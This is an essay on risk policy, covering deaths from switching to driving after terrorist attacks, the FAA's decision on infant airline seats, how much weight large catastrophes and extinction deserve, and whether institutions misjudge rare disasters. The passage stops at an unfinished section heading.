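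Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalyzed the data for those three months and found no significant national increase in miles driven or traffic deaths. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) point out in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so a 3% rise was close to normal. This is a good objection to the figure for all roads, but it doesn't explain the jump on rural interstates.

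Su and colleagues did find an increase in deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. They suggest that people near the attacks drove worse because they were under stress. Research from Israel makes this plausible. Stecklov and Goldstein (2004) found in *Terror attacks influence driving behavior in Israel* that fatal accidents rose 35% three days after an attack. A one-day spike seems more likely to reflect stress than a lasting change in how people travel.

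If stress near New York caused the deaths, they should cluster there, but if people drove instead of flying, deaths should rise wherever driving is easy. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer tested these two explanations in 2012 by comparing the fifty states and Washington, D.C. Ayton and colleagues report that monthly driving rose by an average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant in late 2001, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The rise was larger in states with more highway or more cars per person, and closeness to New York mattered much less. Deaths increased most where driving had increased most, whether or not the state was near New York.

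This supports substitution, but the change in miles accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between states in how much deaths changed. Deaths per mile also rose by about 4%, although moving long trips onto interstates, which are safer than most roads, should have lowered that rate.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths substitution could have caused. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, put American air travel at about 650 million boardings a year and road deaths at 15 per billion vehicle-miles. If boardings fell by the same percentages as passenger miles, airlines lost about 26.5 million in the last three months of 2001. Suppose that every one of those passengers drove 800 miles alone:

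26.5 million × 800 × 15 / 1 billion = 318 deaths

That is close to Gigerenzer's 353, but only because the assumptions are extreme. If half of those people stayed home and the rest traveled two to a car, the toll would fall to about 80. The same method gives a ceiling of roughly 680 deaths for a full year, based on the 56 million passengers that airlines lost between 2000 and 2002, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004). Flying would probably have grown without the attacks, which would raise these figures somewhat.

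Fear of flying probably did cause deaths, but 1,018 in three months or 1,595 in a year are too many to be explained only by people driving instead of flying. In Sivak and Flannagan's own results, most of the extra deaths were on local roads and a disproportionate share of the victims were pedestrians and cyclists, which also suggests other causes. Fear may not explain all the switching either, because new security checks had made flying slower and less convenient.

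Ayton and colleagues also object that driving looks foolish only in hindsight. More attacks might have followed, and a man did try to blow up an airliner 14 weeks later. But a traveler could have worked out how many attacks would make driving safer. Newman and colleagues assume that sober drivers aged about 30, mostly on interstates, run 30% of the average risk. At that rate, the risk of dying on an 800-mile drive is about 3.6 in a million. With 54 million boardings a month, hijackers would have had to kill nearly 200 passengers every month to make flying equally dangerous, or about three planeloads like those of September 11. Travelers in October 2001 could reasonably fear another attack, but they had no good reason to expect three a month.

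### Madrid and London

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Ayton and colleagues describe a study by López-Rousseau, who found that Spaniards took fewer trains for the next two months. They did not switch to driving, which is more dangerous. Road traffic also fell, and so did road deaths.

López-Rousseau suggested that Spain's long experience of terrorism had made people less fearful, and that Spaniards relied less on cars than Americans did. Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people, compared with 808 in the United States. Since traffic declined, many people probably just made fewer trips, which would have made them safer on the road, though they would have missed whatever they had planned to travel for.

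London is a useful comparison because it had also lived through decades of bombings. On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used trends from other years to predict how people would have traveled without the attacks. In about the first nine months after the attacks, passengers made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than predicted, and counts of cyclists on major roads were 10.6% higher than predicted. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were hurt or killed, 214 more than predicted, while car casualties did not rise.

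Driving was often impractical for Londoners because parking was scarce and drivers had to pay £8 a day to enter the center. Cycling was much more dangerous than public transport, with about 153 deaths per billion trips in 2004, compared with 9 on the underground and 5 on buses. Switching from the underground to a bicycle therefore meant about 16 times the risk of death per trip, while switching to a bus probably reduced the risk.

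At most about one in forty of the passengers who stopped taking the underground can have switched to cycling. About 1.1 million people a day traveled into central London by underground, and about 18,000 cycled. Applying the percentage changes to those numbers gives about 78,000 fewer underground passengers and 1,900 more cyclists.

The 214 casualties were also mostly injuries. London averaged 16 cyclist deaths and 3,452 injuries a year, and at that ratio 214 casualties would include about one death. Cyclist casualties were already 35 above the prediction in the first half of 2005, before the bombings, so some of the later excess may have had another cause. The London data are good evidence that people switched to cycling, but the switch killed far fewer people than the bombings did.

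In all three countries, people avoided the type of transport that terrorists had attacked. The harm depended on what they could easily do instead. Switching kills many people only when the alternative is much more dangerous and large numbers choose it. The United States met both conditions better than Spain or London, because it had highways and plenty of cars, and its flights are often too long to replace with anything safer than a car. Three cases can't prove this, especially since the studies did not measure fear directly. But the available alternatives are a more useful guide than the intensity of public fear, because officials can find out before an attack how people would travel if they avoided planes or trains.

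### The decision not to require child seats

A safety rule can cause substitution even if nobody is afraid. In the United States, children under two may fly free on a parent's lap. In 1997 a White House commission recommended that they have their own safety seats, and the NTSB later added the idea to its list of most wanted improvements. The NTSB's staff pointed out that passengers have to stow a bag for takeoff but may hold a child of the same weight.

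The Federal Aviation Administration decided in *Child Restraint Systems* (2005) not to require child seats for babies on planes. It accepted that babies are safer in these seats. But parents would probably have to buy an extra ticket, and the agency feared that some would drive instead.

FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) gives the full calculation. The average group flying with an infant has 2.2 other people, so one more ticket raises its costs by 1/2.2, or about 45%. FAA assumed that a third of families would drive on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Over ten years, 11.3 million of 80 million family trips would move to the road, adding 6.4 billion vehicle-miles. The agency estimated 11.3 deaths per billion of those miles:

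6.4 × 11.3 = 72 deaths

Seats would have saved three infants in the previous 32 years and none in the last 17 of those years, so the agency expected the rule to save at most one infant in the next ten years.

FAA appears to have made a mistake when it multiplied the death rate by 0.53 to allow for careful parents. Newman and colleagues, the source of that figure, use it to adjust for driving on rural interstates, and FAA had already used interstate death rates. The paper's adjustments for drivers of about 30 who have not been drinking are 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.42. Using 0.42 reduces the toll from 72 to about 57, which is still far more than one.

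The share of families who would switch is much less certain. FAA based its estimate for short trips partly on the fact that 95% of travelers already drive that far. But families who fly when almost everyone else drives may have strong reasons to fly. Newman and colleagues avoided the problem by asking how many families would have to switch before the rule did more harm than good. They estimated that seats would prevent 0.4 deaths a year. Their figures imply that if every family drove, there would be about 13.2 more deaths on the road and 5.4 fewer in the air. The break-even share is therefore:

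0.4 / (13.2 − 5.4) = 5%

Their published figure is 5.4%, rising to about 13% if the drives are shorter. By 2011 flying had become much safer, so the rule would save fewer infants. With the FAA's later numbers and the corrected death rate, the rule would do net harm if as few as 1 family in 400 switched from flying to driving.

The NTSB's staff looked for the predicted deaths in past data. Despite the largest drop in flying on record, deaths of children under five in motor vehicles fell from 539 in 2000 to 472 in 2002. But this comparison can't show whether the FAA was right. By the FAA's calculation, there would be only about seven extra deaths a year, including adults, which is too few to detect in national figures. The NTSB itself also attributes much of the decline to child seats in cars.

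For the same reason, nobody will ever identify the families the decision saved. In *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes*, Bishai (2003) thinks this explains much of the disagreement. Investigators can name an infant who died on a parent's lap in a plane crash, but they can't tell which families in car crashes would have flown if the fare had been $100 lower. Bishai says that preferring to save someone with a face and a name "reflects our humanity", but warns that it can lead people to accept more deaths.

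The rule's cost is also an argument against it. Newman and colleagues estimate that, at $200 a ticket, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each life saved, even if no family switched to driving. The exemption remains in force, according to Kaufman's *Allow Carriers on Planes* (2026).

### Checking a safeguard for the same effect

An analyst can use Newman and colleagues' method for other safeguards. It requires an estimate of how many deaths the safeguard would prevent if nobody changed their behavior, what people would do if it made the activity slower, more expensive or more frightening, and how much more dangerous that alternative is for them. The break-even number of people who switch is then:

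deaths prevented if nobody switches / extra risk of death for each person who switches

Suppose that a new airport screening procedure would prevent 10 deaths a year, but its delays would lead some passengers to drive 300 miles alone instead of flying. At Newman and colleagues' rate for careful drivers, each drive carries a 1.35 in a million risk of death, compared with about 0.28 in a million for the flight, so each switch adds a risk of about 1.1 in a million. The procedure would cause as many deaths as it prevents if about 9 million passengers a year switched, or 1.4% of boardings. If the estimate from surveys or past delays is that 5% would switch, the procedure will probably cause more deaths than it prevents, whereas at 0.1% the added driving deaths are a minor concern.

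The calculation should include people who switch to something safer or stay home. A safeguard can also attract people to the safer activity. If stronger cockpit doors reassure nervous travelers enough to fly instead of drive, the doors prevent road deaths even if no hijacker ever tries to break through one.

Redesigning the safeguard is often better than abandoning it when the likely number of switchers is close to the break-even point. The FAA had modeled letting parents use an empty adjacent seat at no charge, and Newman and colleagues favored the idea, as did Bishai. Parents would have had no reason to drive, and airlines would have lost no fares. In 2003 more than a quarter of airline seats were empty, so many infants could have had one. By 2011 only 17% were empty, so the same policy would have protected fewer infants.

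## Whether one large loss should count for more than many small ones

The calculations so far give every death the same weight, whether the person died alone or with thousands of others. Catastrophe aversion means giving deaths more weight when many happen at once, which could overturn many of the results. Anyone who relies on it has to say how much more a large loss should count, and why.

The usual formula gives an event that kills N people a weight of N^a. An event that kills one person has a weight of 1 whatever the exponent a is, so Hazard A, which kills 1,000 people a year one at a time, always has a weight of 1,000 a year. Hazard B, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, has an expected weight of:

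1/1,000 × 1,000,000^a

| Exponent a | Weight of B relative to A | Annual probability at which B would tie with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 1/16 | 1 in 63 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2 | About 16 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2.0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion |

With an exponent of 1 on the number of deaths, a disaster's weight is its expected loss. For a disaster that kills a million people, raising the exponent to 1.2 has the same effect as making the disaster 16 times as likely. With an exponent of 2, a million deaths in one event are as bad as a trillion separate deaths, which is several times the number of people who have ever lived. The choice of exponent can therefore determine the ranking by itself, so it needs its own justification.

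The formula also needs a rule for what counts as one event. Suppose a heat wave kills 1,000 elderly people in a week, each alone at home. With an exponent of 2, their deaths have a weight of 1,000 if each is a separate event and a million if the heat wave is a single event. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) avoids this problem by considering only the total number of deaths. It defines one hazard as more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected deaths but the first has more spread-out possible totals, and it defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out hazard.

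By that definition B is still more catastrophic than A, but how much more depends on whether the exponent of 2 applies to each event or to each year's total. If it applies to each year's total, A has a weight of 1,000², or a million, and B has a weight of a billion. B then counts for a thousand times as much as A, instead of the million times it counts for when the exponent applies to each event.

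### Limits on large accidents

Some regulators use an exponent in their rules for dangerous sites. An analyst estimates how often a site, such as a chemical plant, will have an accident that kills at least N people, and plots this frequency against N on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a straight line on the chart, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line. If the exponent, which is the line's slope, is −1, the maximum allowed frequency falls by a factor of ten when N rises by a factor of ten. A regulator who is averse to catastrophes draws a steeper line, so that the limit falls by more than a factor of ten.

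Under the Dutch criterion for such sites, the allowed frequency of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 10 or more people is allowed at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The British Health and Safety Executive set a single limit instead, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

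At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows a chance of only 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. But the British figure is an outer limit, and operators who meet it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, while Dutch authorities could approve a site above their line if they justified the decision. The British criterion is a single point with no slope, so it does not by itself express catastrophe aversion. Analysts often extend it into a line with a slope of −1, which treats large and small accidents neutrally.

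A line on a chart is also a crude way to apply an exponent. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander pointed out in 1997 that it judges a site only by the worst point on its curve. Imagine two sites under the Dutch criterion:

| | Annual chance of an accident that kills 10 | Annual chance of an accident that kills 100 | Expected deaths per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 9 in a million | 0.09 in a million | 99 | Passes |
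| Site Y | None | 0.15 in a million | 15 | Fails |

Site X has more than six times the expected deaths of Site Y. It is also worse if each accident is weighted by the square of its deaths (1,800 against 1,500 per million years). Even a regulator who believed in that weighting should prefer Site Y, yet the criterion rejects that site. Rheinberger and Treich mainly criticize such limits for having little basis in theory.

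Another approach is to put extra weight on large accidents in a cost-benefit analysis. The standard method multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life, so a death counts the same whatever the size of the accident. British Rail departed from this in 1994, according to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013). Where passengers had a good deal of control, as on station platforms, it valued preventing a death at £715,330, the same as on the roads. Where an accident could affect many people who had little or no control, it used £2 million, 2.8 times as much. For a crash that kills 30 people, this is equivalent to raising the number of deaths to the power of about 1.3, since 30^0.3 is about 2.8. But British Rail derived the multiplier from expert judgments about six factors, including blame and dread as well as catastrophic potential,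 so the part due to the number of deaths alone must have been smaller.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that no function of the number of deaths, N, adequately measures an accident's impact on society, partly because an accident with few deaths can be a signal of worse to come. They are right that the number of deaths is not all that matters, but what an accident reveals about future risk belongs in the estimate of probability. If, after a minor reactor accident, an official raises both the estimated probability of a meltdown and the exponent on N, the official is counting the same information twice.

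### What people choose when asked

A regulator could defend an exponent above 1 by arguing that the public wants it. London Underground had reason to find out whether the public does after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. Its planners expected about half of all deaths on the system to occur in accidents that killed ten or more, so giving extra weight to large accidents would have affected much of its safety budget.

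In early 1994, researchers held 30 discussion groups with Londoners who used both the Underground and cars. Participants talked about the issues together but answered the main questions individually. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that 20% of 222 participants agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% disagreed.

The participants then compared two safety schemes with the same cost, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. About 46% preferred the scheme that prevented small accidents, 23% preferred the one that prevented large accidents, and 31% thought them equally good. Those with a preference said how many small accidents the first scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in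 a small accident.

The researchers later decided that averaging the ratios was a mistake. Suppose half of a group values one kind of safety twice as highly as another, and the other half does the reverse. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though the two halves should cancel out. A corrected method lowered the value for large accidents from 0.98 to 0.79. If each large accident killed 27 people, a value of 0.79 is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.93.

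Participants valued preventing deaths on the Underground more than preventing deaths on the roads. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) attribute this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a large accident. A corrected method reduced the premium from 51% to 16%. Since 2003, Britain has used the same value per life for road and rail.

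In later British research, Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) also found that people's views of a hazard changed their safety priorities much less than the differences in value then used in public policy implied. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, found that people would pay more to prevent deaths caused by a failure of the railway than deaths caused by an adult's own irresponsible behavior. That premium depends on who is to blame, so it would apply to a faulty door that kills one passenger as well as to a derailment.

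The London results are fairly typical. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about lives. Three show catastrophe aversion, three are mixed and 13 show the reverse. In Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's research, for example, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person than the number that kill 300.

In 2010, Rheinberger estimated the exponent directly in experiments. In one, people compared pairs of gambles with up to 100 deaths and gave the number of deaths that would make the two gambles equally bad. Each answer was used in the next question, producing a series of death tolls in which each was worse than the last by the same amount. For most participants, the gaps between tolls widened as the tolls rose, which means that each additional death added less badness and the exponent was below 1. In another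 experiment, people chose between options that differed in how often road accidents happened and how many people they killed, and their choices implied an exponent of 0.84.

The three results that do show aversion come from unusual settings. One involved 22 senior French administrators who were responsible for local safety and might have been thinking about their jobs. In another, about nuclear accidents, people responded to the number of possible deaths and largely ignored the probability, as one would expect if dread were causing probability neglect. The third came from asking people whether to sacrifice one person for certain, and a similar study later found the opposite.

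However, people's answers to these questions can change with the wording. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people, and officials can save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone. Among people who read the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read the same outcomes as deaths. When James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

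Some participants also seem to have based their answers on something other than how much the deaths mattered. The Londoners doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, because each one has its own unpredictable cause. They may therefore have preferred the other scheme because they didn't believe the equal numbers they were given. Participants in Rheinberger's research thought officials should be held accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as chance events. That view concerns blame and doesn't imply that the victims of a large accident matter less.

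An exponent below 1 implies that each victim counts for less as the death toll rises. At 0.84, each victim of an accident that kills 300 people counts for only 40% as much as someone who dies alone. This would be hard to justify to a victim's family, and the most likely psychological explanation, that people grow numb as death tolls rise, doesn't justify it. The experiments do undermine the claim that the public demands that large accidents get extra weight, at least for accidents with fewer than about 1,000 deaths, the range most of the studies used. They provide little evidence about what people would want, after some thought, for an event that kills a million.

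### Fairness and catastrophe avoidance

Avoiding large losses can conflict with sharing risks fairly. A catastrophe-averse person prefers a fixed number of deaths to an uncertain number with the same average, but Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who prefers a more equal distribution of individual risks must have the opposite preference.

Two people are enough to see why. Suppose that a project will cause one expected death. Under the first plan, one person is certain to die and the other is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The second plan is fairer, but there is now a 25% chance that both people die, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that neither does. With an exponent of 2, the expected weight of the fair plan is:

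(0.5 × 1²) + (0.25 × 2²) = 1.5

The unfair plan has a weight of only 1, so someone with that exponent would rather have one person certain to die than have the two share the risk. More generally, if two people's independent risks have a fixed sum, the chance that both die is greatest when their risks are equal.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested for catastrophe aversion by asking people to choose between two risks to a population of 100. Either one person, not yet identified, would certainly die, or each of the 100 would face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice because it rules out multiple deaths. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test in 1988, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

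Keller and Sarin also asked participants how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders at risk from a disease. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to half of them, leaving that half with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00, a difference nobody would notice. The participants almost certainly chose equal doses because they seemed fairer, so the result is weak evidence about their attitude to large losses.

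Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, which is rarely true in a catastrophe. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) extends the proof to some cases in which risks are linked, but linked risks can also remove the conflict between equity and catastrophe aversion. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% risk and they can never both die. Officials seldom have such an option. Suppose a plant could explode and kill everyone nearby. Building it in a city would expose 10,000 people to a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, while building it in a remote area would expose 100 people to a chance of 1 in 100,000. The expected deaths are the same, but catastrophe aversion favors the remote site, even though each neighbor there faces 100 times the risk.

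An official may still choose the remote site because of the public interest in avoiding disasters, but also has to explain to those 100 people why they should bear the extra risk, and perhaps offer them compensation.

### When a large loss causes further harm

The best reason to give a large loss extra weight is that it does damage which the same number of separate deaths would not. Imagine a city with 100 intensive care beds and 1,000 patients who each need one for a week. With a bed, 20% of patients die, and without one, 80% do. If the patients fall ill at a steady rate through the year, there are always enough beds and 200 die. If they all fall ill in the same week, the toll is:

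(100 × 0.2) + (900 × 0.8) = 740 deaths

The sudden outbreak kills almost four times as many people, but an analyst can count the extra 540 deaths directly, without using an exponent. Adding an exponent as well would count the effect of the overloaded hospital twice.

The direction of the adjustment depends on what people lose and can't be determined from the number of deaths alone. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the US president and vice president, who do not travel together because the country needs one of them to survive. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a family of four should instead fly together. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, splitting up does not change anyone's chance of survival, but flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

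Very large disasters can also destroy the institutions that people need for recovery. Courts may be unable to award compensation, and insurers may fail along with the companies they insure. These effects could be serious, but they justify a smaller exponent than regulators have sometimes used. Suppose the million deaths from Hazard B carried a 10% chance of a social collapse that killed another 10 million people. This risk would add an average of a million deaths to each disaster and double B's expected loss to 2,000 deaths a year, which is equivalent to raising the exponent from 1 to 1.05.

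The population simulations by Bodemer and colleagues, which count the victims' lost descendants, don't justify an exponent above 1 on the number of deaths. In their simplest model, the sudden event does more damage only because its deaths come sooner. If both hazards killed twice as many people, both losses would double, as they would with an exponent of 1. The difference in damage was larger when the victims were children and young adults, but that is a reason to give more weight to young victims, including those who die one at a time on the roads.

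### Extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the strongest case for giving a single large loss extra weight in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so the second war would also prevent what could be nearly all of human history.

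The N^a formula can't capture this argument. Killing 100% of humanity instead of 99% increases the number of deaths by about 1%, and their weight by only about 2% even with an exponent of 2. The difference matters to Parfit because nobody can recover from extinction. OpenAI uses a related idea in its safety framework when it asks whether a harm is irremediable.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a series of experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Nearly all participants thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was bigger than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

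The share rose to nearly half when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. About half chose the second step when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. So the first answers seem to reflect attention to the immediate deaths more than a settled view that the future doesn't matter. The reminders could have pushed people toward the researchers' view, but about half of those asked to consider the long-term consequences still disagreed with Parfit.

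Their disagreement may be reasonable. Parfit's conclusion depends on the claim that it is bad if future people never exist. Many philosophers deny this because, they argue, someone who never exists cannot be deprived of anything. A person with that view still has strong reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone alive, but no reason to treat it as a million times worse than those deaths.

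For people who do count future lives, the difficulty is that the numbers can overwhelm everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save:

10^16 × 10^(−12) = 10,000 expected lives

A government would then have to choose a program that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion over one that was certain to save 9,000 people from malaria. Yet nobody can tell whether a program has lowered the chance by that much, had no effect or raised it by the same amount. Anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome could therefore claim the whole budget for preventing it.

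Ignoring very small probabilities, the obvious remedy, creates its own problem. Suppose you can save 10 people for certain, or accept a 99% chance of saving 100. The gamble looks better, and so does giving up another 1% of the remaining chance to save 1,000. After a thousand such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. To avoid this result, you have to refuse one of the trades, even though it offers ten times as many lives for a slightly smaller chance of saving them. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas developed this kind of argument in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* and concluded that every consistent way of ranking the options has some unwelcome result.

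A practical decision can often avoid the paradox by leaving future generations out of the calculation. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in the next century has an expected loss of 8 million deaths, or 80,000 a year. The chance would have to be about 1.5% a century to match the 1.16 million people who die on the world's roads each year. Someone who thinks the danger is well above that doesn't need Parfit's argument to take it very seriously. If they think it is one in a billion, their case for acting depends nearly entirely on that argument, and they should have good evidence that a proposed safeguard would reduce the danger at all.

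## Whether institutions overreact to rare catastrophes or neglect them

Critics of spending on rare catastrophes usually assume that institutions err only by spending too much on frightening disasters and too little on everyday harms. Their best-known evidence comes from American studies that compared what the government did about various risks with the harm it could have prevented. But research on how people learn about rare events suggests that institutions may also do too little about rare catastrophes.

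### How EPA staff ranked environmental problems

In *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA staff compared 31 environmental problems. Four work groups each ranked the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as ruined crops. They used whatever data the agency had and filled the large gaps with their own judgment. They did not merge the four rankings, because that would have meant deciding how many cancer cases are as bad as a dead lake. They also ignored how voluntary, familiar or fairly distributed each risk was.

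The cancer group ranked two risks joint first: indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and workers' exposure to chemicals. Abandoned hazardous waste sites ranked eighth. Yet according to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, waste sites were receiving extensive public attention and federal money, while indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less. EPA also compared the staff's views with opinion polls.

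| Problem | Risk, according to staff | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Chemical plant accidents | High | High | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High | Medium | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High | Low | Low |

The waste sites that critics usually cite are not a dread risk, because any cancers a leaking dump causes appear one at a time over many years. An accident at a chemical plant, by contrast, can kill thousands of people in a night, as one did at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The staff thought this risk was high and EPA's effort low, even though the public was worried about it. The exercise is good evidence that the agency's effort did not match the risks, but it doesn't show that the agency put too much effort into preventing catastrophes.

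It also doesn't show that public fear caused the mismatch. GAO also blamed the dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which gave EPA little freedom to set priorities across problems. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, lists bureaucratic habits, poor data, statutes and public pressure as causes. Other agencies were responsible for workplaces and consumer products, which explains some of the low effort in the table.

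The EPA called its focus on low-risk problems "not necessarily inappropriate", because its attention might have kept those risks low. The staff ranked only the risk that remained, so a program that had worked perfectly would have looked like a waste of money.

### The cost of saving a year of life

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States and converted their results to net cost per year of life saved. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

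In Tengs's data, the median cost of saving a year of life was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control could save about 147 through medicine. The think tank NCPA gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus refining plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or at least $28 million per life.

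Tammy Tengs and John Graham later estimated what the country could gain by moving the money among 185 measures for which they could estimate national costs and effects. Each year, the country was spending about $21 billion on these measures and preventing about 57,000 deaths. If it had paid for the most cost-effective ones first until the money ran out, it could have prevented about 60,000 more.

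That figure is best read as an upper limit, because much of the $21 billion was not in any public budget. If the government repeals a rule on factory emissions, the factory's owner keeps the savings, and no hospital gets a larger budget unless someone raises taxes to pay for it.

Critics also object that the government never adopted most of the toxin controls in the data. The $2.8 million median therefore covers rules that analysts had studied, including many that regulators had rejected, perhaps because of their cost. Tengs and Graham accounted for how widely each measure was used, so this objection is stronger against the median than against their estimate of 60,000 lives.

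Neither study measured fear. Toxic substances tend to score high on unknown risk as well as dread, and some of the laws that govern them require regulators to disregard cost. To show that dread was responsible, researchers would need dread ratings for the hazards in the data. They could then check whether the country pays more per year of life saved to control the more dreaded hazards, after allowing for differences in the law. Even clear evidence that dread raised spending would mostly concern cancers that kill people one at a time. It would suggest that money was misallocated among chronic harms, but would not support the critics' complaint about spending on catastrophes.

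### Learning about rare events from experience

People who read about a disaster and people who live with the possibility of one can react to it in opposite ways. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Israel, who chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed a random outcome from that button's gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

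In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like paying for a safeguard, and it was slightly better than the gamble, which had an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned from the buttons.

The main reason is that people take small samples. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or about seven times per button. An event with a 10% chance of occurring on each press has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of not appearing in seven presses. Even people who see the event usually see it too seldom. If 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, they will see the event twice on average, but about 392 will see it fewer than two times, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often. Across the six problems, 78% of the students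 saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied.

The same thing can happen over a career. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance each year, 74% of officials who work for 30 years will never see one (0.99^30 = 0.74) and may underestimate the danger. The other 26% will see at least one, which is more than the average of 0.3 per career, and may overestimate it. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave extra weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently, so an official who has just been through a disaster is likely to overestimate the danger.

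Psychologists disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) cite Fox and Hadar's argument that they do, but maintain that some underweighting remains even without sampling error. This matters because, if unlucky samples are the only problem, officials can correct it by publishing the odds.

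Later experiments suggest that publishing the odds isn't enough. People were told the odds, then chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, seeing the result each time. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds they came to prefer the gamble. There is a 77% chance of five rounds passing without the large loss, so its absence is almost no evidence that the stated odds were wrong.

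These experiments used trivial sums of money, and the rarest event in Hertwig and colleagues' problems had a probability of 2.5%, far higher than that of most catastrophes. They can't show how a ministry will treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. But they help explain how people can overrate remote dangers they have read about, because of probability neglect, yet be indifferent to the risk from a dam upstream.

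### Risks that nobody has experienced

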